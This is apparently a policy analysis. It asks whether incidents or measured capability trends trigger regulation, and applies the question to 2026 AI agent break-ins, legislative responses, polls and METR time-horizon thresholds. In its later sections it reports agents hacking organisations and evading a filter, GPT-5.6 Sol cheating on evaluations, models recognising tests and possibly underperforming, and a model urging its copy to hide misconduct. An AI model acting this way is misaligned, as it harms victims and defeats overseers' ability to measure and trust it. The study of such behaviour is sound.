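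Secrecy can remove cases too. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at a Soviet plutonium plant near Kyshtym, and the authorities evacuated about 10,000 people. The Soviet Union didn't acknowledge the explosion until 1989, so the accident could hardly have prompted a treaty before then, and it rarely appears in lists of warning shots.

Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *Recalibrating risk* that their volume studies oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises that were typically followed by some regulatory change. They offer mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as possible examples of crises without significant change. The US Acid Rain Program of 1990, by contrast, was adopted without a preceding crisis. Sorting cases this way takes judgement, since Congress reorganised the federal disaster agency the year after Katrina.

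A better method is to choose countries first and then see what happened to them. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) does this for 85 countries. Under a UN framework, governments had graded their own disaster policies from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as early warning. The researchers compared each country's disasters in 2007–2011 with its own long-term average, then checked how far its grades had moved by 2011–2015.

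About three-quarters of the countries reported improvement, but those with unusually frequent or severe disasters improved no more than the others, and if anything slightly less. This held whether the researchers counted events, deaths, people affected or economic losses. Chile and Japan are both rich countries that had suffered far more than usual. Chile's average grade rose by 0.85 points, while Japan's barely changed.

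The grades are an imperfect measure. If a flood revealed that a warning system didn't work, an honest official would lower the grade even if parliament had passed a stricter law. The study is strong evidence against the idea that disasters reliably bring reform, but it is weaker evidence about industrial accidents, because natural hazards have no manufacturer for a government to regulate.

### Are the rules any good?

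A binding rule can still address the wrong problem. There is little direct evidence on this because most researchers have studied whether and how policy changed. According to a summary of *Policy Shock*, the book that ends with Balleisen and colleagues' chapter, responses to a crisis range from "cosmetically masking inaction" to tighter standards. Wiener's (2014) conference slides, *Recalibrating Risk*, list other options, including replacing officials, requiring disclosure, raising penalties, reorganising agencies and paying for research. Several of these steps can make a government look busy without reducing the danger.

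Rules written in haste after an accident may be poor. In *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, Hemesath (2025) proposes that when an event creates an opportunity for new rules but nobody has a worked-out solution, policymakers fall back on "ad-hoc solutions". These are simple guides such as the precautionary principle, which favours caution when the evidence is incomplete. The theory describes how policymakers choose, and an improvised rule could still turn out well.

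A government can also prepare too narrowly for a repeat of the last disaster. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States moved its disaster agency into a new department focused largely on terrorism. According to the Scholars Strategy Network, Birkland's research links this shift to a loss of disaster-management capacity that became obvious when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005.

A rule may achieve its aim and still leave people worse off. Germany's nuclear phase-out removed the risk of a German reactor accident, but coal replaced some of the lost electricity, and air pollution from coal kills people every year. Wiener includes such side effects among the things to examine after a crisis, along with the risk reduced and the cost.

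Some rules made after disasters directly address the failure that caused the disaster. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, which killed more than 100 people. The company had not tested the medicine for safety, and no law required it to. A food and drug bill had been stuck in Congress since 1933. The version that passed in 1938 required manufacturers to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it.

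Much therefore depends on whether anyone finds out why the accident happened before lawmakers choose a remedy. Wiener distinguishes commissions that a government appoints after a particular crisis from standing bodies that investigate one crisis after another. A standing body, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board, already has staff and procedures when a plane crashes. It can also compare the crash with earlier ones, including many the public has forgotten.

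## What did the AI incidents of 2026 change?

None of the federal bills to restrict AI models had become law by 1 December 2026, a little over four months after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Developers had voluntarily paused some training and testing and held back one new model. Several state attorneys general had demanded documents or asked OpenAI to keep them, and California's had sued.

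| 2026 | Companies | Legislatures | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI admits its role in the breach (21st) | House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act (23rd) | |
| August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training (18th); Anthropic announces a halt to outside hacking tests (31st) | | Fifteen state attorneys general ask OpenAI to keep its records (3rd); Alabama issues a subpoena (20th) |
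| September | OpenAI announces a broader pause (by the 25th) and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (28th) | House members announce the Stop Rogue AI Act (9th); Sanders and Casar unveil their superintelligence ban (23rd); a Senate subcommittee holds a hearing (30th) | Australia's prime minister reveals a breach (24th); the US announces an AI incident channel with China (25th); six companies sign a White House accord (29th); California issues a subpoena and an official confirms a federal investigation (30th) |
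| October | Anthropic discloses two more incidents (9th and 23rd) | House in recess | |
| November | | Kill Switch Act still in committee (26th) | California sues OpenAI (16th) |

### What the companies stopped

OpenAI first paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, on models it was preparing to release. That pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. This time OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools, and would resume training only when confident in additional safeguards.

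The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra came closest to what the sample rules would require, because it kept a new model away from users. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI delayed the release because its own researchers had raised safety concerns. The model was far better at completing tasks, but it also did things that nobody had authorised. The July breach may have made OpenAI's leaders more willing to listen, but the immediate reason for the delay was the model's behaviour before release.

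In response to the incidents, Anthropic stopped outside evaluations of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Stopping the evaluations addressed a real weakness, because one testing company, Irregular, had run the tests in which models from Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations. But outside hacking tests also produce the scores that a metric trigger depends on, so Anthropic suspended one of the measurements that might have warned of the next incident.

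No law required any of these pauses. The companies decided when each one began, what it covered and what would end it.

Companies also searched their records. Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. In *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, the lawyer James Dempsey cites a count of tens of thousands of incidents across the leading developers. That total can't show that agents became more dangerous after July, because companies were also looking harder for incidents. Google's models, for instance, had already hacked three companies in May. A trigger based on the number of reported incidents would have had the same problem.

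### What Congress did

Congress moved more slowly than the two-day gap between OpenAI's announcement and the AI Kill Switch Act suggests. Lieu and Moran had written their bill before the announcement, and the FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that its sponsors had released in June, according to Broadband Breakfast. The breach drew attention to both bills, much as Kingdon's theory would predict for solutions developed in advance.

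The breach also prompted new proposals. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, cited it when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), their bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines for identifying, tracking and controlling AI agents, a much milder remedy than a shutdown order.

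The House had little time to pass any of these bills. After its summer break, it had only the week of 14 September before it left again until after the midterm elections. Speaker Mike Johnson said on 13 September that Congress could not rush AI legislation. The next day President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". He was responding to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called for slower development, and to the heads of rival companies who had agreed with Amodei.

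The Senate hearing on 30 September, "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", dealt directly with the breach. Senator Hawley chaired it. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that it ended without agreement on next steps.

The elections improved the bills' prospects, though not immediately. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Lieu has become chair of the House Democratic caucus, the party's fourth-ranking post in the chamber. But the FRONTIER Act may lose its Republican co-author, Obernolte, who had not signed on to Trahan's revision. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. Trump said before the elections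 that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, thinks he might have to reconsider on AI because the issue has support in both parties.

One modest change was a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, which more than two dozen members from both parties had joined by November. When an AI system malfunctions, the members plan to use their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find the cause and advise Congress. The caucus can't compel anyone to act, but it might shorten disputes over what happened.

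The AI restrictions with the most momentum that month were limits on chip sales to China, which lawmakers wanted to add to the annual defence bill. These had little to do with rogue agents. Lawmakers had been working on them for some time, and a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset gave them a new reason to hurry. A dramatic event can therefore help a restriction advance even when it reveals nothing new about what AI models can do.

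### What governments did

The White House accord asks its six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) to set up internal controls and use outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding". Senator Blumenthal replied at the hearing that companies could choose to stop being morally bound.

The United States also announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents, and the two countries planned a further exchange by November. The channel has a similar purpose to the early-warning treaty that followed Chernobyl, though it is much less formal. It would let the two governments warn each other about a runaway agent, but it does not commit them to restricting one.

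State officials used stronger legal tools. On 3 August, the fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. Such a letter makes requests and implies a threat, but the Alabama subpoena that followed formally demanded documents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in early September and issued his own subpoena on 30 September, by which time he was investigating "incidents", in the plural. He sued in November.

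On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website for health-spending statistics. The website held only aggregate figures, and the agent reached no personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public more than three months later, after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it.

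### Voluntary, binding or already under way?

The changes developers made to what they did with their models were voluntary. Legally binding responses required OpenAI to produce information or defend itself in court. A judge could eventually order more than that, but none of the subpoenas stopped a model from running.

Several other steps that might look like reactions had begun earlier:

- The European Commission gained its enforcement powers in August under a law from 2024.
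- New York had settled its RAISE Act before the breach.
- The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition, was already investigating leading AI companies when OpenAI disclosed the breach, according to Axios. An official confirmed the investigation to Reuters only on 30 September.

The clearest binding restriction on particular models also came before the Kill Switch Act. When the bill's sponsors announced it, they noted that the Department of Commerce had used export controls to limit access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking ability (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*). Officials were reacting to what the models could do, but no published rule had set a score at which the controls would apply, so this was not a metric trigger in the strict sense. It still counts against the idea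 that governments will act only after something goes wrong.

### Did the public change its mind?

Most Americans were uneasy about AI well before July. In August 2025, 68% wanted the government to regulate it for public safety (Ipsos, *Most Americans support government regulation of AI*, 2025). In May 2026, 77% of registered voters told Fox News that regulation was extremely or very urgent (Balara, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026). It is easier to tell whether the incidents changed anyone's mind when the same pollster asked the same question before and after them.

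The best comparison comes from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), which asked adults whether AI would do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives. The share answering "more harm" rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. In September it was 53%, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The large rise therefore came before the breach, and no similar rise followed it.

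The March poll surveyed 1,397 adults by telephone and had a margin of error of 3.3 points, according to eMarketer's *US Consumers Are Generally Concerned and Not Very Excited About AI* (2026). If the September sample was about the same size, the margin of error on the change between the two polls is about 4.7 points (3.3 × √2). A real rise of two points could go undetected, but a rise of ten almost certainly wouldn't.

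Support for regulation rose slightly in other polls. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 66% in favour of more regulation in October, six points more than in December 2025. But the breach happened about seven months into that ten-month period, so some or all of the increase may have come before it.

Reuters and Ipsos asked 1,277 adults online in September whether AI was having a negative effect on society. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% said it was, up from 36% in August and the highest share since the pollsters first asked the question in March. The three-point rise is within the sampling error for two polls of this size, and both polls were taken after the breach.

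Two more polls asked whether AI was moving too fast. Early in 2026, 60% of registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. In October, 64% of adults told AP-NORC that AI was developing "too fast", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The polls asked different populations different questions, so the four-point gap means very little.

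| Poll | Answer | Before the breach became public | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March) | 53% (September) |
| Navigator Research | Want more regulation | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October) |
| Reuters/Ipsos | AI has a negative effect on society | | 36% (August), 39% (September) |
| Fox News, then AP-NORC | AI is moving or developing too fast | 60% (early 2026) | 64% (October) |

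The wording of a poll question can affect the result more than a summer of incidents does. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll that autumn, 57% said AI was bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. This is 18 points higher than the figure in a similar Reuters/Ipsos poll. Nearly everyone in the ABC poll chose between good and bad, whereas half of the Reuters/Ipsos sample said they were unsure or gave no answer. Treating the two polls as one series would therefore wrongly suggest a large change in opinion.

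The incidents don't seem to have made rogue agents the public's main fear either. In September, Quinnipiac found that 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33% more about autonomous agents. In the same survey, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. But there is no matching figure from March, so support for restrictions may have been just as strong before the breach.

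The incidents may have changed how much people care about AI, but these questions only measure what people think about it. Someone who already wanted regulation in March could have made it a higher priority by October without changing any of their answers about harm. Navigator did find that a growing share wanted the president and Congress to prioritise AI, although inflation and the economy still mattered more. Birkland's work on disasters also suggests that attention would change more than opinion.

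### Reading the midterm vote

An NBC exit poll found that 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, put the split at 23% "crucial" and 33% "major", but they say the question was about data centres alone, while Crowell & Moring say it also covered AI. Either way, a voter furious about an electricity bill and one frightened by the Hugging Face breach could have given the same answer.

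Electricity bills were a big issue in the campaign. Critics blamed rising prices on data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, because they use so much power. Democrats had begun to unite around the issue about a year before the election, well before the breach. But voters cared most about the economy, fuel costs, corruption and the state of democracy. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue.

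CBS also found that people who expected AI to do more harm than good tended to oppose a data centre near them. General distrust of AI may have added to the opposition, or people who disliked a local building project may have come to distrust AI as a result. An exit poll can't distinguish between these explanations. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safety rules and supports the Kill Switch Act, said voters had sent an "overwhelming message rejecting Big Tech". Voters who reject Big Tech don't necessarily support an emergency shutdown power.

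Voters adopted some binding restrictions directly. Ballots in ten states included 41 local measures to restrict data centres, and voters sided against the industry in all but one, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Some measures were only advisory, but others imposed bans, temporary halts or limits on energy use. Many arose from complaints about high costs, which were closer to a standing condition than an incident. Those complaints produced more new law than the Hugging Face breach did, though the law restricts data centres rather than AI models.

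### One episode without a comparison

The effect of the incidents is hard to separate from that of other events that autumn. In the first half of September, before the Reuters/Ipsos poll and the Senate hearing, Amodei called for a slowdown and a researcher at his company resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone within a decade. Both could have happened without the incidents. In the poll, 69% of respondents had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, so that news alone could have moved opinion.

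Other countries can't be a clean comparison because people there read about the breach too. The later incidents aren't separate tests either, because officials and journalists had already spent two months thinking about Hugging Face when Google's break-ins became public in September.

Four months of inaction by Congress is also hardly any evidence that incidents fail to produce restrictions. Governments adopted binding rules 26 months after the global alert over SARS and 28 months after scientists reported the ozone hole. Suppose that under one theory, half of all incidents like this lead to a national law within two years, with the laws spread evenly over that time, and under a second theory, none ever do. Under the first theory, the chance of a law within four months is 0.5 × 4/24, or about 8%, so Congress would have passed nothing by late November about 92% of the time, compared with 100%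 under the second. Someone who had thought the two theories equally likely should now give the first a probability of 0.92/1.92, or about 48%.

The harm was also small. Nobody died at Hugging Face, and Congress might respond very differently to an AI-assisted attack that killed a thousand people. In mid-November, outages disrupted email, air travel and banking and added to public worry about AI, although the administration said they were unconnected. If Congress passes a kill-switch law in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much the July breach contributed.

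### Emergency powers, lawsuits or more information?

Lieu argues that powerful systems can go rogue or resist human control, so the government needs clear authority to shut them down. Several safety groups, including ControlAI, backed his bill. The Hugging Face breach is fairly weak support for it. Hugging Face had locked the agents out a week before anyone knew whose they were, and OpenAI stopped all work with the research model five days after that discovery. An emergency order could have stopped that work at most five days sooner. The power would matter more if an incident were still going on, or if the developer refused to stop.

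Hawley would rather rely on liability. He told the hearing that a company whose faulty product hurts people should have to compensate them, as in any other industry. His bill with the Democrat Chris Murphy, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking. Under this approach, nobody has to decide in advance which score or event is dangerous enough to trigger restrictions. But damages depend on the harm done, and the agents at Hugging Face did little known harm despite having very deep access. A lawsuit might therefore cost OpenAI less than the harm that access could have caused.

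Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the victim of the cyberattack, thinks existing cyber laws are probably sufficient, according to *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (Bolt, 2026). The attorneys general gave his view some support in the autumn when they began their investigations without waiting for Congress. Thierer also opposes the Kill Switch Act, partly because he thinks OpenAI's system did what its developer had directed it to do. If they are right, enforcing current law and securing test environments would be enough. Their case is weaker for a model that is still dangerous after its first break-in, because a subpoena would not shut it down.

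At the hearing, Chris Painter, the president of METR, asked companies and the government to publish more about what models can do, how well the safeguards work and when agents misbehave. He said agents can now complete tasks that take human experts days, and that they work so fast and in such numbers that people often can't supervise them in detail. Companies therefore use AI systems to watch other AI systems. Publishing more would not stop a model, but companies have been slow to disclose even basic facts under the voluntary system. Google confirmed its models' break-ins four months after they happened, once The Wall Street Journal had asked about them.

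## How well do measured trends work as triggers?

A measurement can give warning before anyone is hurt, but METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of AI progress, has become too imprecise near the top of its range to support an exact limit. Crossing a threshold has also had only modest effects so far. OpenAI released a model that had reached the company's highest level of hacking danger, though it limited who could use the model's full hacking abilities, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

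### What a measurement offers

A score comes early and also has degrees, so a law could require better security at one level and forbid release at a higher one, whereas a break-in either happened or didn't. Repeating the test on each new model produces a trend, which a government can use to estimate how long it has to prepare. If the best model could handle four-hour tasks and that length doubled every 196 days, models would handle 16-hour tasks in about 13 months.

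Using measured trends as triggers can also push companies to staff their security work. In a talk, *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, Chris Painter (2025), then METR's policy director, said that leaders of AI companies tend to treat the teams that improve models as essential to the business and security as nice to have. He explained that this changes once a company has promised particular safeguards at a particular level of capability. Unfinished security work could then delay the next product, so the company hires people to do it. An incident trigger probably creates less of this pressure, because a company can't plan its product schedule around the date of a future break-in.

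### How METR estimates a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and reported that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

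1. METR assembles self-contained tasks with clear success criteria, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version it introduced in January 2026 has 228.
2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it estimates them.
3. It runs the model on each task several times and marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
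4. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, imply an h of about 12 hours and a β of about 0.6. On that curve the model would complete 80% of 70-minute tasks, 46% of 16-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. Because the decline is so gradual, a model with the same β and an h of 16 hours would complete 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 46%, a small difference on which to base a ban.

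The number describes how hard the tasks are, though people often misread it as the time a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do.

### A rule that fires at 16 hours

If a law had suspended deployment of any model with a 50% time horizon of 16 hours or more (about two working days), three models from 2026 would have come close to suspension.

| Model | Estimate | 95% interval | Does the rule fire? |
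|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | Over 270 hours | | Yes |

The result for GPT-5.6 Sol depends entirely on how the testers score cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compared the spread in results to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 in boots. METR (2026) caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal how the task's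 tests worked. METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which would keep Sol on the market. Discarding them instead removed the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

Lawmakers could write METR's usual practice into the rule, but then the more a model cheated, the lower it would score. Breaking into a test's hidden files is also close to the skill that a rule about dangerous models should detect. METR didn't regard any of the three figures as robust. It used Sol's other benchmark scores and the long-run trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals, which is a reasonable expert opinion but not a measurement.

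Claude Mythos Preview raises a different problem, because the rule's threshold is 16 hours and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The interval for the model's estimate runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, so Anthropic could cite the low end and a regulator the high end in a dispute over whether the model crosses the threshold.

Even when a model doesn't cheat much, its estimated time horizon depends on debatable statistical assumptions. METR (2026) examined its assumptions in March and found that reasonable alternatives mostly lowered the estimates for recent models. In one check, an analyst altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered data showed better performance. This happened because occasional failures on trivial tasks flatten the fitted curve,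 which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks, and the change removed those failures.

The same post explained a mistake that METR had fixed that month. The fix cut some recent horizons by up to 20%. A 20% correction would reduce an 18-hour horizon to 14.4 hours, so under the rule a regulator would have suspended that model by mistake. Changes to the tasks can also raise a model's horizon. GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214 when METR updated its tasks in January 2026, five months after OpenAI had released the model. A three-hour limit would have allowed GPT-5 at its release but restricted it after the update.

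The rule would also need someone to run the test on time. METR typically takes at least one to two weeks, and it doesn't promise to cover every model. In early September its tracker still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon.

### Level or growth?

The 16-hour rule is a level trigger. A growth trigger depends on the rate of change instead. For example, a law might require extra testing across the industry if time horizons double in less than 100 days. In January, METR (2026) published several sets of figures that could be used to judge whether that condition had been met.

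| Trend measured from | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

(The 2019 trend on the new tasks keeps the old estimates for the earliest models.)

The 100-day rule applies only if the trend is measured from 2024 and METR uses its new tasks. A later start date picks up a change of pace sooner but relies on fewer models, while an earlier one gives a steadier figure that would take years to reflect a real acceleration. The choice also affects how long a government would have to plan. A rise in the time horizon from four hours to 16 is two doublings, which would take about six months at the fastest of these rates and 13 at the slowest.

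Measuring growth has one advantage, which is that many errors cancel out. If METR had timed slow workers and every task really took half as long as it thought, a rise in the time horizon from four hours to eight would become a rise from two hours to four, which is still one doubling. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

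An error that affects only the long tasks would not cancel out. If the eight-hour tasks really took six hours, an apparent doubling from four hours to eight would be a rise of only 50%. This is a real concern because in January METR had human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger workers had attempted the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

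The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI, while beyond that range difficulty climbs steadily with length. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range between March 2023 (GPT-4) and December 2024 (OpenAI's o1), so the uneven scale probably accounts for some of the rapid growth measured in that period.

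A growth trigger could also fire on a temporary burst. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, put recent growth at about tenfold a year but expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing spending. A growth rate also does not identify which product is dangerous, so a regulator who learned that horizons were doubling every 89 days would still have to decide whose model to restrict.

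### When the tests run out

A test is saturated when models pass nearly all of it, so it can no longer separate a good model from a better one. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new set of tasks as "now nearly saturated" only a month after the tasks' release. A METR employee predicted in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that colleagues might struggle to create software tasks hard enough to remain unsaturated through the year.

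METR estimates a model's ability using a mix of tasks it can and can't do. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence to set an upper limit on the estimate of its ability. This made it unclear whether the apparent acceleration that winter was real.

Once a test is saturated, it can no longer show that a model is not dangerous, which is the most useful evidence a test can provide for a trigger. Painter pointed out in 2025 that developers' case for safety rested on showing that their models were unable to do harm. When a model passes every task, the developer has to show instead that its safeguards work, which is harder to test.

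METR published its next update on 20 November. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI tests, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

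Open-ended tasks are more like real work, but they are harder to use in a legal rule because people have to judge the results. A computer can check whether a program runs, and that result is hard to dispute. If a suspension depended on whether METR's staff found a model's ideas useful, the developer would certainly challenge their judgment.

Forecasts based on trends can also be too slow. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a separate test, in which models must answer without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the testers' median forecast was that time horizons on this test could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. Later in 2026, they estimated GPT-6 Astra's horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes, and it too had nearly saturated their tasks. A regulator who had used that forecast to schedule new safeguards would have been more than a year late.

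### From a score to a danger

Time horizons measure success at tasks chosen partly because a computer could grade them. One of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026), notes that horizons in visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than in software. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the tasks are so contrived, and the sample of human workers so small and biased, that the chart shows almost nothing about AI's wider effects. This goes too far, since a chart whose horizons span several orders of magnitude can still be informative despite large errors. But his criticism is a fair reason not to treat a 16-hour time horizon as the point where danger begins.

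Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with data from inside AI companies. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. If Naam is right, a trigger that used METR's trend to predict automated research would fire too early.

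Hacking may be different, because an attack resembles a benchmark task in one important respect: it either works or it doesn't. An attacker can also afford failures that an employer can't. With a 10% chance of success at each of ten independent attempts, at least one succeeds about 65% of the time. (Real attempts are less independent than that. GPT-5 always failed about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, however often METR ran them.)

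The damage also depends on who has the model and what obstacles they face. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, argue that assessors need to go beyond isolated measures of capability and work out how harm would happen, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Suppose 20 criminals each use a model in one attack, with a 10% chance of success. On average, two attacks succeed. If safeguards block nine in ten attempts, the average falls to 0.2, but a rule based only on the model's capability score would treat both situations alike because the score is the same.

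### Goodhart's law and models that notice the test

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that AI companies already compete over time horizons. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original data had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most in 2025, and that the topics of those tasks were public. A company that trained its model on similar problems could raise the score considerably, perhaps without meaning to.

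It can be hard to tell whether a model has memorised test tasks. Opus 4.6's time horizon dropped from 12 hours to about 7 when METR left out the few public tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on them. METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the public research tasks, and METR suspected that it was just unusually good at that kind of problem. A court would have had trouble deciding which figure to use.

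Companies now want a high horizon to advertise, but a legal limit such as the 16-hour rule would make them want a low one. A developer that ran its own test could give the model poor tools or too little time. It could also train the model to fail the test's tasks while keeping the underlying skill.

Models may distort test results on their own. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test it was in. A model that recognises a test can behave better than it otherwise would, or deliberately perform badly. OpenAI had also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. The misbehaviour was obvious, which gave METR some reassurance because it suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less,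 since they might have learned to avoid detection.

That makes the next model's score hard to interpret. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra in none. Astra may be much better behaved, or it may have recognised a test modelled on a famous incident. A perfect score on a limited number of cases also leaves some doubt. If a model had no failures in 100 cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, which would be 36 agents in a group the size of the one that used the message board in July.

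### What happened when models crossed a line

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated Sol High in hacking and in biological and chemical risk. In early August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in hacking, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September, less than eight weeks after Sol's rating, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level in hacking.

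OpenAI then released the model to selected customers on 3 September and planned to add ordinary subscribers soon afterwards. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI said only a small group of testers would get the full capability. So the measurement led to limits before anyone had reported a victim of Astra, which no incident trigger could have done. But the limits were much weaker than a suspension, and OpenAI itself had set the threshold, decided that Astra had crossed it and judged its own safeguards sufficient.

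A safeguard triggered by a metric may also not apply where the danger is. Sol's High rating came with protections for the version customers use. The attack on Hugging Face began two days after OpenAI published the rating, in an internal test with the hacking filters switched off.

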